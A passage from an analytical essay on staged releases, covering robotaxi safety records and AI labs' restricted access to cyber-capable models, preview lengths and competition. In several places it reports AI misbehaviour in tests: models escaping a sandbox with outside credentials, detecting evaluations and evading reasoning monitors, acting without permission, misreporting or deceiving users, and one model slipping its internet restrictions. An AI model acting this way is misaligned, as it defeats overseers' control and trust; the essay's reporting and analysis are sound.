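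Tesla's critics point to an earlier count in Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, which lists 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, nearly all of them driven with a staff member in the car. That is one crash every 57,000 miles, while Tesla estimates that the average American driver has a minor crash every 229,000. The comparison is unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report the slightest contact and human drivers usually don't. Counted the same way, Waymo has a crash every 98,000 miles. With only 14 crashes to go on, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles or so to one every 105,000, so it may have been no worse than Waymo's. But Tesla also took until December 2025 to correct a July crash report from property damage to an injury that needed hospital treatment, which is a reason to wait before trusting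 a recent count of zero.

### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, expanded its service faster than it learned from operating it. In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire department had complained that robotaxis got in the way of its crews. Days later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

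On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of not showing it the video of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

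Cruise's cars had driven roughly five million miles without a driver by then. According to the table above, that is enough to learn about minor injuries but well short of the 14 million needed for serious ones. A longer limited stage probably wouldn't have included a case of a pedestrian ending up under a car. But it would have given Cruise time, before putting more cars on the streets, to deal with the complaints it had already received from the fire department.

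### Which lessons each company recovered

Tesla and Waymo both found faults in their software by testing it on public roads. Tesla's customers drive almost everywhere, so they encounter fog, railway crossings and strange junctions sooner than a fleet in a few cities would. Waymo admits that its cities have hardly any snow. But Waymo's cars have no driver to correct their mistakes, so the company can see what its software does alone.

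Neither company's early stages were good at revealing harm that develops slowly or appears only at scale. A Tesla driver may watch the road closely in the first month and stop by the tenth, and critics say the name Full Self-Driving encourages this. A Safety Score can't detect the change because it was earned before the driver had the software. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road and jammed traffic. Because one stalled car is only a nuisance, a trial with a few dozen would hardly have shown the problem.

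Tesla's method also depends on drivers being able to supervise a machine that is nearly always right, a skill few people had in 2020. Tesla's Safety Score rewarded smooth driving rather than this skill. Waymo's passengers don't have to learn anything, though police officers and road crews do.

Institutions adapted more readily to Waymo than to Tesla. California first allowed driverless cars in 2018, and in April 2026 the DMV made the biggest changes to its rules since then, adding more oversight of data and new enforcement tools (California Assembly, 2026). In November the DMV could bar Waymo from freeways while the service continued on city streets. NHTSA had to catch up with Tesla's software after millions of cars were equipped to run it. Others can also learn from Waymo's crash data, which it publishes, while Tesla withholds the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business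 information.

### The people who didn't opt in

Tesla's drivers asked for the beta, and Tesla warned the first of them that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time. Nobody asked for the consent of pedestrians, of the road crews whose closed lanes Waymo's cars entered, or of children getting off school buses.

Van de Poel accepts public approval in place of individual consent, and Waymo comes closer to having it than Tesla does, at least in California. Waymo needs permits from the DMV there, and when it wanted to serve wider areas with a new vehicle, it had to submit its passenger safety plan to the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). Tesla's supervised software needed no such permission because the law treats the person at the wheel as the driver. That person agreed to take the risk and the responsibility, but couldn't agree on behalf of everyone else on the road.

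Waymo can reply with its crash figures. If its comparison is right, its cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly three fewer per million miles. A slower rollout would then also have hurt people who had no say in it. This is a good argument for widening Waymo's service on city streets today. It was much weaker in 2020, when nobody had driven enough miles to support it, and it still doesn't apply to freeways.

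## Holding back one dangerous capability after launch

After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. AI developers try to restrict a single model in a similar way, giving the public most of its capabilities and only vetted users the ones that could cause serious harm. Separating software repair from software attacks is much harder than marking a freeway on a map, because repairs and attacks both start with finding the flaw.

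### Ways to withhold a function

A feature flag is enough when the function is a separate part of the product. OpenAI kept GPT-4's ability to read images switched off for the public in early 2023 and opened it to subscribers later that year. The model could recognise some people in photographs, and OpenAI still held back that ability by training the model to refuse to name anyone from their face. Voice Engine, an OpenAI tool that imitates a person's voice from a short recording, was easier to hold back because it was a separate product. OpenAI showed it in 2024, gave it to a few partners, and a year later had still not released it to the public.

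A developer can't switch off a model's skill at hacking like this, because it is part of the model's general ability to understand code. The developer can instead put a classifier, a program that looks for dangerous requests, between the user and the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes this setup in Fable 5.2, the current public version of Anthropic's strongest model. The classifiers block requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) and most biology research. An older model answers the blocked requests instead, as with Fable 5.

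Developers can also train the model itself to refuse. To measure the effect of this training, OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login check, and counted how many each version carried out. The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. It still completed only 2.0% without its surrounding filters, which OpenAI removes for vetted defenders, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). To serve defenders who needed more, OpenAI had to train another version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%.

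A third method gives people the model's results without direct access to it. Since August 2026, Anthropic's business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security, in which Mythos 5 scans their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model. This method seems the most promising compromise for the small hospitals and utilities that a trusted access programme leaves out, though it helps only with the tasks the product's designers thought of.

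### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic began by withholding a whole model, Mythos Preview. It gave access to partners it named in April 2026, including Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, said that Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally and would first try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model. This amounts to a staged rollout of the safeguards.

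In June, Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, which cites the Financial Times. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Only a week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to Glasswing members. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively and that they interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure measures inconvenience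 to users and is little guide to how well the safeguards resist attackers. Within three days researchers had reportedly got around them, and a US government order then made both models unavailable for almost three weeks.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. According to Xataka, both use the same model, but Fable adds safeguards on biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

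On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for security professionals that it had run alongside Glasswing for about six months, and created three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* lists who can apply. The Defense tier, for work such as analysing malicious software, is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The Red Team tier, for authorised attacks, is open only to organisations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and covers testing of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government vet its members together. People who have not been vetted can still use the public models to find and repair flaws in their own code, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic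 espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

When Anthropic announced the wider access, it also reported how many flaws its partners had found. That number is a good argument that more defenders would benefit from access, but it can't show that the vetting keeps attackers out.

In November, Anthropic loosened the restrictions on the public version. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, so the change should mean fewer false alarms. To confirm this, outsiders would need to know how many real attacks each version stops.

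### Daybreak and Fairwind

OpenAI admits both individuals and organisations to its programme, Daybreak, which has had two tiers since 10 August 2026. Blue removes the filters around the ordinary model for defensive work. Red adds specially trained models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people who look for new flaws or test whether an exploit works. Applicants prove their identity, sign legal statements about how they will use the model and accept monitoring. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups it calls frontline defenders, including local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

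OpenAI's evidence for opening GPT-5.6-Cyber was its own assessment that the model reached the "High" level of cyber capability on its scale but not "Critical", the level above. It planned to publish a system card with further tests later.

Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that days before the August expansion, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it classed the model as Critical, made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. It then gave vetted defenders a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber.

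Google opened its Fairwind programme on 2 September with more than 650 partners. It gave governments, operators of essential services and makers of widely used software access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, a tool that writes and checks repairs. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with the public models. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says that early access gives defenders a "vital adaptation window", an idea similar to Toner's buffer. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's background, only the applicant's security staff may use the model, the organisation must track their use of it, and nobody may share or resell access.

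Four weeks later Google gave Fairwind members its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cyber safeguards. The public had no access at that stage, so the launch was both a limited preview of a whole model and a trusted access programme. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that businesses paying for the API and subscribers to the AI Ultra plan come next, with no date for everyone else. The first group was chosen for being trustworthy and important, but the next group only has to pay, so the safeguards will have to work by the time it gets access.

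### Did defenders repair their software first?

All three companies say that the delay lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. Defenders have found many flaws. The table compares the number found with the number fixed, where both figures are public.

| Flaws counted | Date | Found or reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, by Mozilla | By 22 May | 271 | 271 | 100% |
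| Open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Of these, high or critical severity | 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Survey of 33 organisations, plus Anthropic's own scanning | 6 October | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 | 7% |
| Open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 2 November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

Most of the May figures come from the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), but the two for open-source flaws of every severity come from the Cloud Security Alliance. The November row uses a count that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, made from Anthropic's public ledger.

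Mozilla could repair everything quickly because it owns the code and employs the people who work on it. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design the repairs. In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of fixes. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time a maintainer gets before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Maintainers also already had too much work.

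The first explanation no longer holds for the flaws reported in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) records only 15 more fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. The second explanation still has some support. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger also appears to leave out what partners repaired in their own software, so it can't show that Glasswing as a whole failed.

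The third explanation is probably the most important. Anthropic said in October that it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was short of people to check the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to take them in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received, and 19 of those described no vulnerability. Cloudflare, by contrast, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers. It may have helped that Cloudflare ran the model itself and knew its own code.

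Only two of Garrity's 442 flaws are known to have helped an attacker. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found "something fishy" in the May figures and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing the details. The October total has the same weakness because it comes from a survey of Anthropic's own partners. Anthropic believes the true number of flaws found is at least five times higher. Without more repairs, that would make the share fixed even smaller.

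Firefox is the best evidence for the head start, but it also shows a limit. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says that each round of work with Anthropic's models has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Yet he also says that Mythos 5.2 did about twice as well at finding them as Mythos 5.1. Software that is safe from attackers using this spring's model may therefore be vulnerable to attackers using next spring's.

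### What vetted users teach about misuse

Developers also hope to learn how people might misuse a capability before they release it widely, but vetted users mostly show them when they are blocking people who mean no harm. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced requests, and OpenAI raised the figure after security researchers complained of persistent refusals. Google likewise says it is using feedback from the first Argon users to refine the model's safeguards.

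A developer has to let people attack its safeguards to learn how well they work. These users can't provide that test, because the programme has removed the safeguards for them. Someone testing a bank's defences with Mythos, for example, has no safeguards to get around. Even the Amazon researchers, whose company was in Glasswing, reportedly found the weakness in Fable's safeguards by attacking the public version.

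Vetted users provide examples of expert attacks. Penetration testers and criminals use many of the same techniques, so records of authorised work could help a developer train its classifiers. Anthropic keeps data on the use of Mythos for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But vetted users were already skilled, so a developer can learn little from their records about novices who could do no damage without the model, because vetting excludes them.

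Often the request doesn't show whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a program that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while the public model refused. A thief might want the same program, so OpenAI's protection depends on knowing who is asking. This makes a defender's account worth stealing, and since 1 September individuals in Daybreak have had to log in with a physical security key.

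Identity checks also don't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Over the summer, some of the world's most sensitive organisations had access to Mythos 5 with some of its safeguards lifted. Mythos 5.2 did much better, but it also suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2, and Anthropic admits that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

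### How soon open models catch up

A developer that publishes its weights can't withhold a function in any of these ways, because people can strip the safeguards from their own copies. The remaining option is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some experiments, though one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss model did not work. They are less sure that it could work for hacking, because a model learns to attack and defend software from much the same material. An open model that is good enough at programming will therefore probably be able to hack too.

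The head start lasts until somebody publishes such a model. Casper and colleagues estimate that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and Lambert estimates 6 to 18 months. The first estimate is based on studies of general ability from 2024 and 2025, and the gap in hacking may be different. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. That would give defenders 8 to 14 months from the launch of Glasswing in April.

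For many flaws the lead may already be shorter. Anthropic says that an unnamed security firm tested Mythos 5.2 against other leading models, which together found five in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in eight weeks, which also suggests a shorter lead. Garrity thinks that the longer a flaw waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix it first, but an attacker could equally find it.

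A delay of months is long enough for an organisation that can repair its own code, but far too short for the open-source flaws if the ledger is even roughly right. On 2 November, 4,866 reported flaws were still unrepaired. At the autumn's pace of 15 fixes in eight weeks, the maintainers would need about 50 years to repair them. Even if the ledger recorded only one in ten fixes, they would need about five years.

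## How long the limited stage lasts and what competition does to it

Volunteer maintainers may need years to repair the flaws that Mythos found, but the public got a closely related model about two months after Anthropic's first partners did. That limited stage was long by the standards of 2026. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to subscribers after 13 days, whereas OpenAI had kept GPT-3 behind a waitlist for almost a year and a half. Competition is the obvious explanation for shorter limited stages, because a company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't. The dates partly fit this explanation, but they also fit others.

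### Ten releases compared

The table gives the number of days from when a company first let partners, customers or the public use a product to when the product became generally available. A product counts as generally available even if customers have to pay for a subscription. Earlier access for safety testers doesn't count.

| Product | First outside access | General availability | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
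| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 (smallest version) | 5 November 2019 (full model) | 264 |
| GPT-3 interface | 11 June 2020 | 18 November 2021 | 525 |
| DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator | 6 April 2022 | 28 September 2022 | 175 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 | 0 |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | About 60 |
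| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | From 4 September 2026 | 1 to a few |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

The entry for GPT-6 Astra is vague because paying ChatGPT users got the model at different times. On 3 September OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organisations and promised it to those users "over the coming days". According to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*, an OpenAI manager wrote a day later that it had reached Plus, the cheaper of the plans concerned. Some subscribers waited longer.

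The other figures also depend on definitions. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that paying users could open GPT-6.2 Astra on the day OpenAI announced it. By that measure, the limited stage lasted zero days. But SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, had been working with the model since 26 October. Counting from that date, the stage lasted 22 days. Product labels don't settle the question either, since Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes the model as "in preview" in two OpenAI products where any subscriber could use it.

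The end date is just as imprecise. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's announcement of 13 October, describes the model in its title as "now available for everyone", but people needed a Pro or Ultra subscription and developers had to pay for the API (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). ChatGPT, by contrast, was free to anyone from the start. Plus subscribers could use GPT-6 Astra for long jobs and programming, but to use it in the ordinary chat window they needed a plan costing at least $100 a month, which allowed 50 messages a week.

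Two rows each cover two models. The end date for Mythos Preview is the release date of its public successor, Fable 5. The 264 days for GPT-2 run from the public release of a weak model to the release of the full one.

### Have the stages become shorter?

The limited stage for OpenAI's main language models has shortened, though not steadily, from 525 days for GPT-3 to a few days or none for the latest. After ChatGPT, OpenAI often skipped it. Paying subscribers got GPT-4 on launch day in March 2023, and GPT-5 was available to free users as well when it launched in August 2025. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-5.6, which had a 13-day limited stage, but it did this at the US government's request.

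Sora is another exception to a simple decline. OpenAI gave it to a group of artists and film-makers in February 2024 and opened it to subscribers almost ten months later, at a time when new chatbots came out without any preview. The four longest stages in the table were all for things OpenAI had not offered the public before, such as its first commercial interface or its first video generator. Its later language models followed a product that people already used. Novelty may therefore explain as much of the difference in length as the release year does.

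Eight of the ten releases are OpenAI's, and all ten are famous, so the table can't give a trend for the industry.

A recent preview leaves little time to find rare faults. Suppose 1,000 people each use a product ten times a day. In a 13-day preview they would use it 130,000 times, and if nothing went wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 43,000. Over the 175 days of DALL-E 2's limited stage, the same group would have reached 1.75 million uses, which lowers that limit to about one in 583,000. A company can make up the difference by inviting 13 or 14 times as many people, but a 13-day preview would still miss a harm that first appears in the fifth week.

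### Testing before launch

A company could make up for a short preview by testing longer beforehand, but newspaper reports suggest that OpenAI shortened its testing too. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet its May launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days to test new models, when they used to get months. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and attributed the shorter tests in 2025 partly to automation. Both newspapers relied mostly on unnamed sources.

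The record for GPT-6.2 Astra is firmer because the testers published their own dates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the group got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. It received launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 18 days in all, but only a week with the launch candidates.

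It still found an important problem. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone get around the screening. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request in this test, even with OpenAI's filters switched off. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

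The public would probably not have noticed the weakness, because the model refused every request throughout when the filters were on. It would have mattered to anyone who got past the filters, and to vetted users, for whom OpenAI may switch them off. Testers could find the problem in days because they already had a test for it and the model failed that test almost every time. The reports about GPT-4o and the models of 2025 raise the harder case of a fault that nobody has yet written a test for.

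Some of the time cut from the limited stage is now spent on use inside the companies. When Google announced Argon, thousands of its employees were already using it for debugging, research and large software projects, according to Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon*. That is a bigger group than many previews have had, and Google can watch it closely. But software engineers at one company are less varied than the public, and they are unlikely to include frightened teenagers or swindlers.

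### How long a model lasts

Some models are now replaced within weeks of release. Google removed Argon from the Gemini app on 18 November, when it launched a successor, Neon, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). That was 49 days after Google announced Argon and 36 days after subscribers got access to it. Google had launched two other models of the same generation, Carbon and Hydrogen, in the previous eight days.

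OpenAI moved at a similar pace. It introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, its cheaper general-purpose model, at its developer conference on 29 September and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, 49 days later. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest flagship for 75 days. These intervals measure how long each model was the latest, and a company may keep an older model available after that. Argon's interval instead measures how long people could choose it in the app.

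The limited stage has to be short when models are replaced quickly. A company that launches a new model every seven weeks and previews one at a time can't run a preview for longer than seven weeks, just as frequent software releases limit the length of a canary. In practice the limit is much lower, because the company also wants to sell each model for a while.

They also waste some of what users have learned. A law firm that began checking Argon's work on 13 October might have known by mid-November which of its answers to trust. Then Neon replaced Argon. Neon scored higher on programming and other practical work, but in one test of factual knowledge its hallucination rate (how often it made things up) was 13.9%, against 4.3% for Argon. A lawyer who had learned to rely on Argon's facts would have been wrong to rely on Neon's in the same way, and could not go back to Argon in the app.

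### Signs that rivals set the pace

The dates around DALL-E 2 fit the competitive explanation well. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anybody could download, on 22 August 2022. Thirty-seven days later, OpenAI removed the waitlist for DALL-E 2. OpenAI said at the time that it had used the preview to strengthen its filters. Both explanations may be true, since competition could have given OpenAI a new reason to finish its safety work that September.

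Launch dates sometimes seem chosen with rivals in mind. OpenAI announced GPT-4o, after the reported week of tests, one day before Google's annual developer conference in 2024. In November 2026 Google and OpenAI launched five models in nine days: Carbon on the 10th, Hydrogen on the 12th, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th and Neon on the 18th. Bloomberg (2026) noted that OpenAI's launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI advertised a better result than Anthropic's Fable on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Frequent launches will often coincide by chance, though, and a well-timed announcement doesn't prove that a company shortened its tests.

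OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the company had fallen behind its rivals' release pace. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had beaten Astra on some programming tests, and Google's Carbon had scored higher on an independent index at a lower introductory price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

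Customers add to the pressure. OpenAI gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for every day they went without GPT-6 Astra, counting from 3 September, and Sam Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout. These users were waiting for the public version, which lacked the most dangerous cyber abilities, but each further day of caution still meant OpenAI had to give away more usage.

Companies' own rules also allow for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) bars OpenAI from deploying a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, but lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protection stronger than the rival's. The clause doesn't mention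 the length of a preview, but a company that needs fewer safeguards can launch sooner.

Google's behaviour fits this pattern less well. In May it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but the model never appeared, according to Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026). Argon was its first flagship since February, and Bloomberg reported before the launch that some people inside Google feared it might not match its rivals, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google therefore had strong reasons to sell Argon at once. It still began with a small group of defenders, though that stage lasted only 13 days. Tulsee Doshi, who leads product for the Gemini models, said that starting small gave Google more confidence.

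### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against a simple race. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, planned for October 2026, after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model deceived people more than its predecessor had.

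Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning it gave up less often when a task became hard. But such a model may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI. The news came out one day before its developer conference, where the company would normally show its best work, and it showed GPT-6.1 Sol instead. It went another seven weeks without a new flagship while its rivals moved ahead. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would probably have released the model with a warning.

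According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, although it may have been much milder. On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore seems to hold back a model when a fault is serious enough, and to release it with a published admission when the fault is smaller. Outsiders don't know how serious a fault must be for OpenAI to hold a model back, or whether that threshold changed between September and November.

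OpenAI also stopped work for safety reasons during the same weeks. On 20 September a model in training that was supposed to be offline got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models until it had better precautions. By mid-November it had resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg. A pause like this lengthens the time between models, which gives users and institutions longer to get used to the last one, but it doesn't lengthen previews.

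Calls for a slower pace have had less visible effect. An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no major laboratory announced that it would. In September 2026 the heads of two laboratories, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asked for slower development themselves. Two months later, companies made five launches in nine days. The launches didn't strictly contradict those calls, since Altman and Amodei were talking about how fast the most powerful systems advance, and some of the November models were small and cheap. But if each company waits for the others to slow down, their public agreement that everybody should slow down changes little.

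### Causes other than competition

Better testing would let developers shorten a preview without making it less safe. They can now learn some things before launch that they once learned only from outside users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on the model's use inside the company, on forecasting misbehaviour by replaying employees' programming sessions, and on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. OpenAI had nothing like this when it opened GPT-3 to selected developers in 2020.

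The argument holds only while the tests are trustworthy. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the programs that monitor its reasoning. If that continues, OpenAI will be relying more on tests as models get better at detecting them. Outside use would then become more valuable, which is a reason to lengthen previews.

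Smaller changes between models could also justify shorter stages, because a company needs to learn less about a model that closely resembles the last one. SecureBio's results support this in part. It found no clear jump in biological ability, with GPT-6.2 Astra a little better than its predecessor on some tests and worse on others. Yet the early version had almost entirely stopped refusing a dangerous kind of request, so a model's behaviour can evidently change a lot even when its ability changes little. Some gains in ability were also larger. Rojas writes that OpenAI reported a 22-point gain on one of its hacking tests and classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with a High ability to improve AI systems.

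Limited computing capacity usually has the opposite effect and makes stages longer. An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-6 Astra's release was staggered partly because such a large model strained capacity and partly because of cyber risk. GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than a third as much per task on one test of professional work, so OpenAI could give it to more people on the first day. That would explain why the September launch had stages and the November launch did not, even if rivals and safety played no part. A preview that exists mainly because a company is short of computers may teach nobody anything, even if it lasts for months.

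Competition probably shortens the search for undiscovered faults, because an extra week of looking is certain to delay the release and may find nothing. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that competition has less effect on how a company handles faults it has already found and judged serious. The dates alone can't confirm this. Companies could make it much easier to check by announcing the conditions for general release at the start of a preview. On 30 September, Google gave no date for Argon's general release. When the release came two weeks later, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had finished its safety work or had simply waited as long as competition allowed.

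## Launches delayed or narrowed by governments

Governments sometimes decide when a company can release a product, a choice Google made for itself when it opened Gemini 4 Argon to subscribers. Some governments have kept a product out of one country or region while people elsewhere used it, creating an unplanned regional launch. In June 2026 the US government narrowed access to two companies' newest models worldwide. People can learn from such a delay if somebody gathers evidence from those who already have the product and the company can still change it for the rest.

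| Product | Who stepped in, and why | How long people waited | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, in the EU | Ireland's data protection regulator, which had not seen Google's privacy assessment | About four months after the first countries, until 13 July 2023 | Google added privacy notices and controls |
| ChatGPT, in Italy | Italy's data protection regulator, over privacy and children's access | Four weeks, in April 2023 | OpenAI added privacy notices, forms for objecting and an age check |
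| Fable 5, everywhere | US Commerce Department, over national security | 19 days, from 12 June 2026 | Anthropic retested the model and added a filter |
| GPT-5.6, everywhere | US government, which asked OpenAI to limit access over security concerns | 13 days, from 26 June 2026 | Approved customers used the model and hired experts attacked it |

### Bard's late arrival in Europe

Google opened Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, and in May it announced a "worldwide" launch that left out the EU. In June it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, that it wanted to launch in the EU that week. According to Neowin, the commission had neither received a detailed briefing nor seen a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people's personal data. Google postponed the launch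 by about a month.

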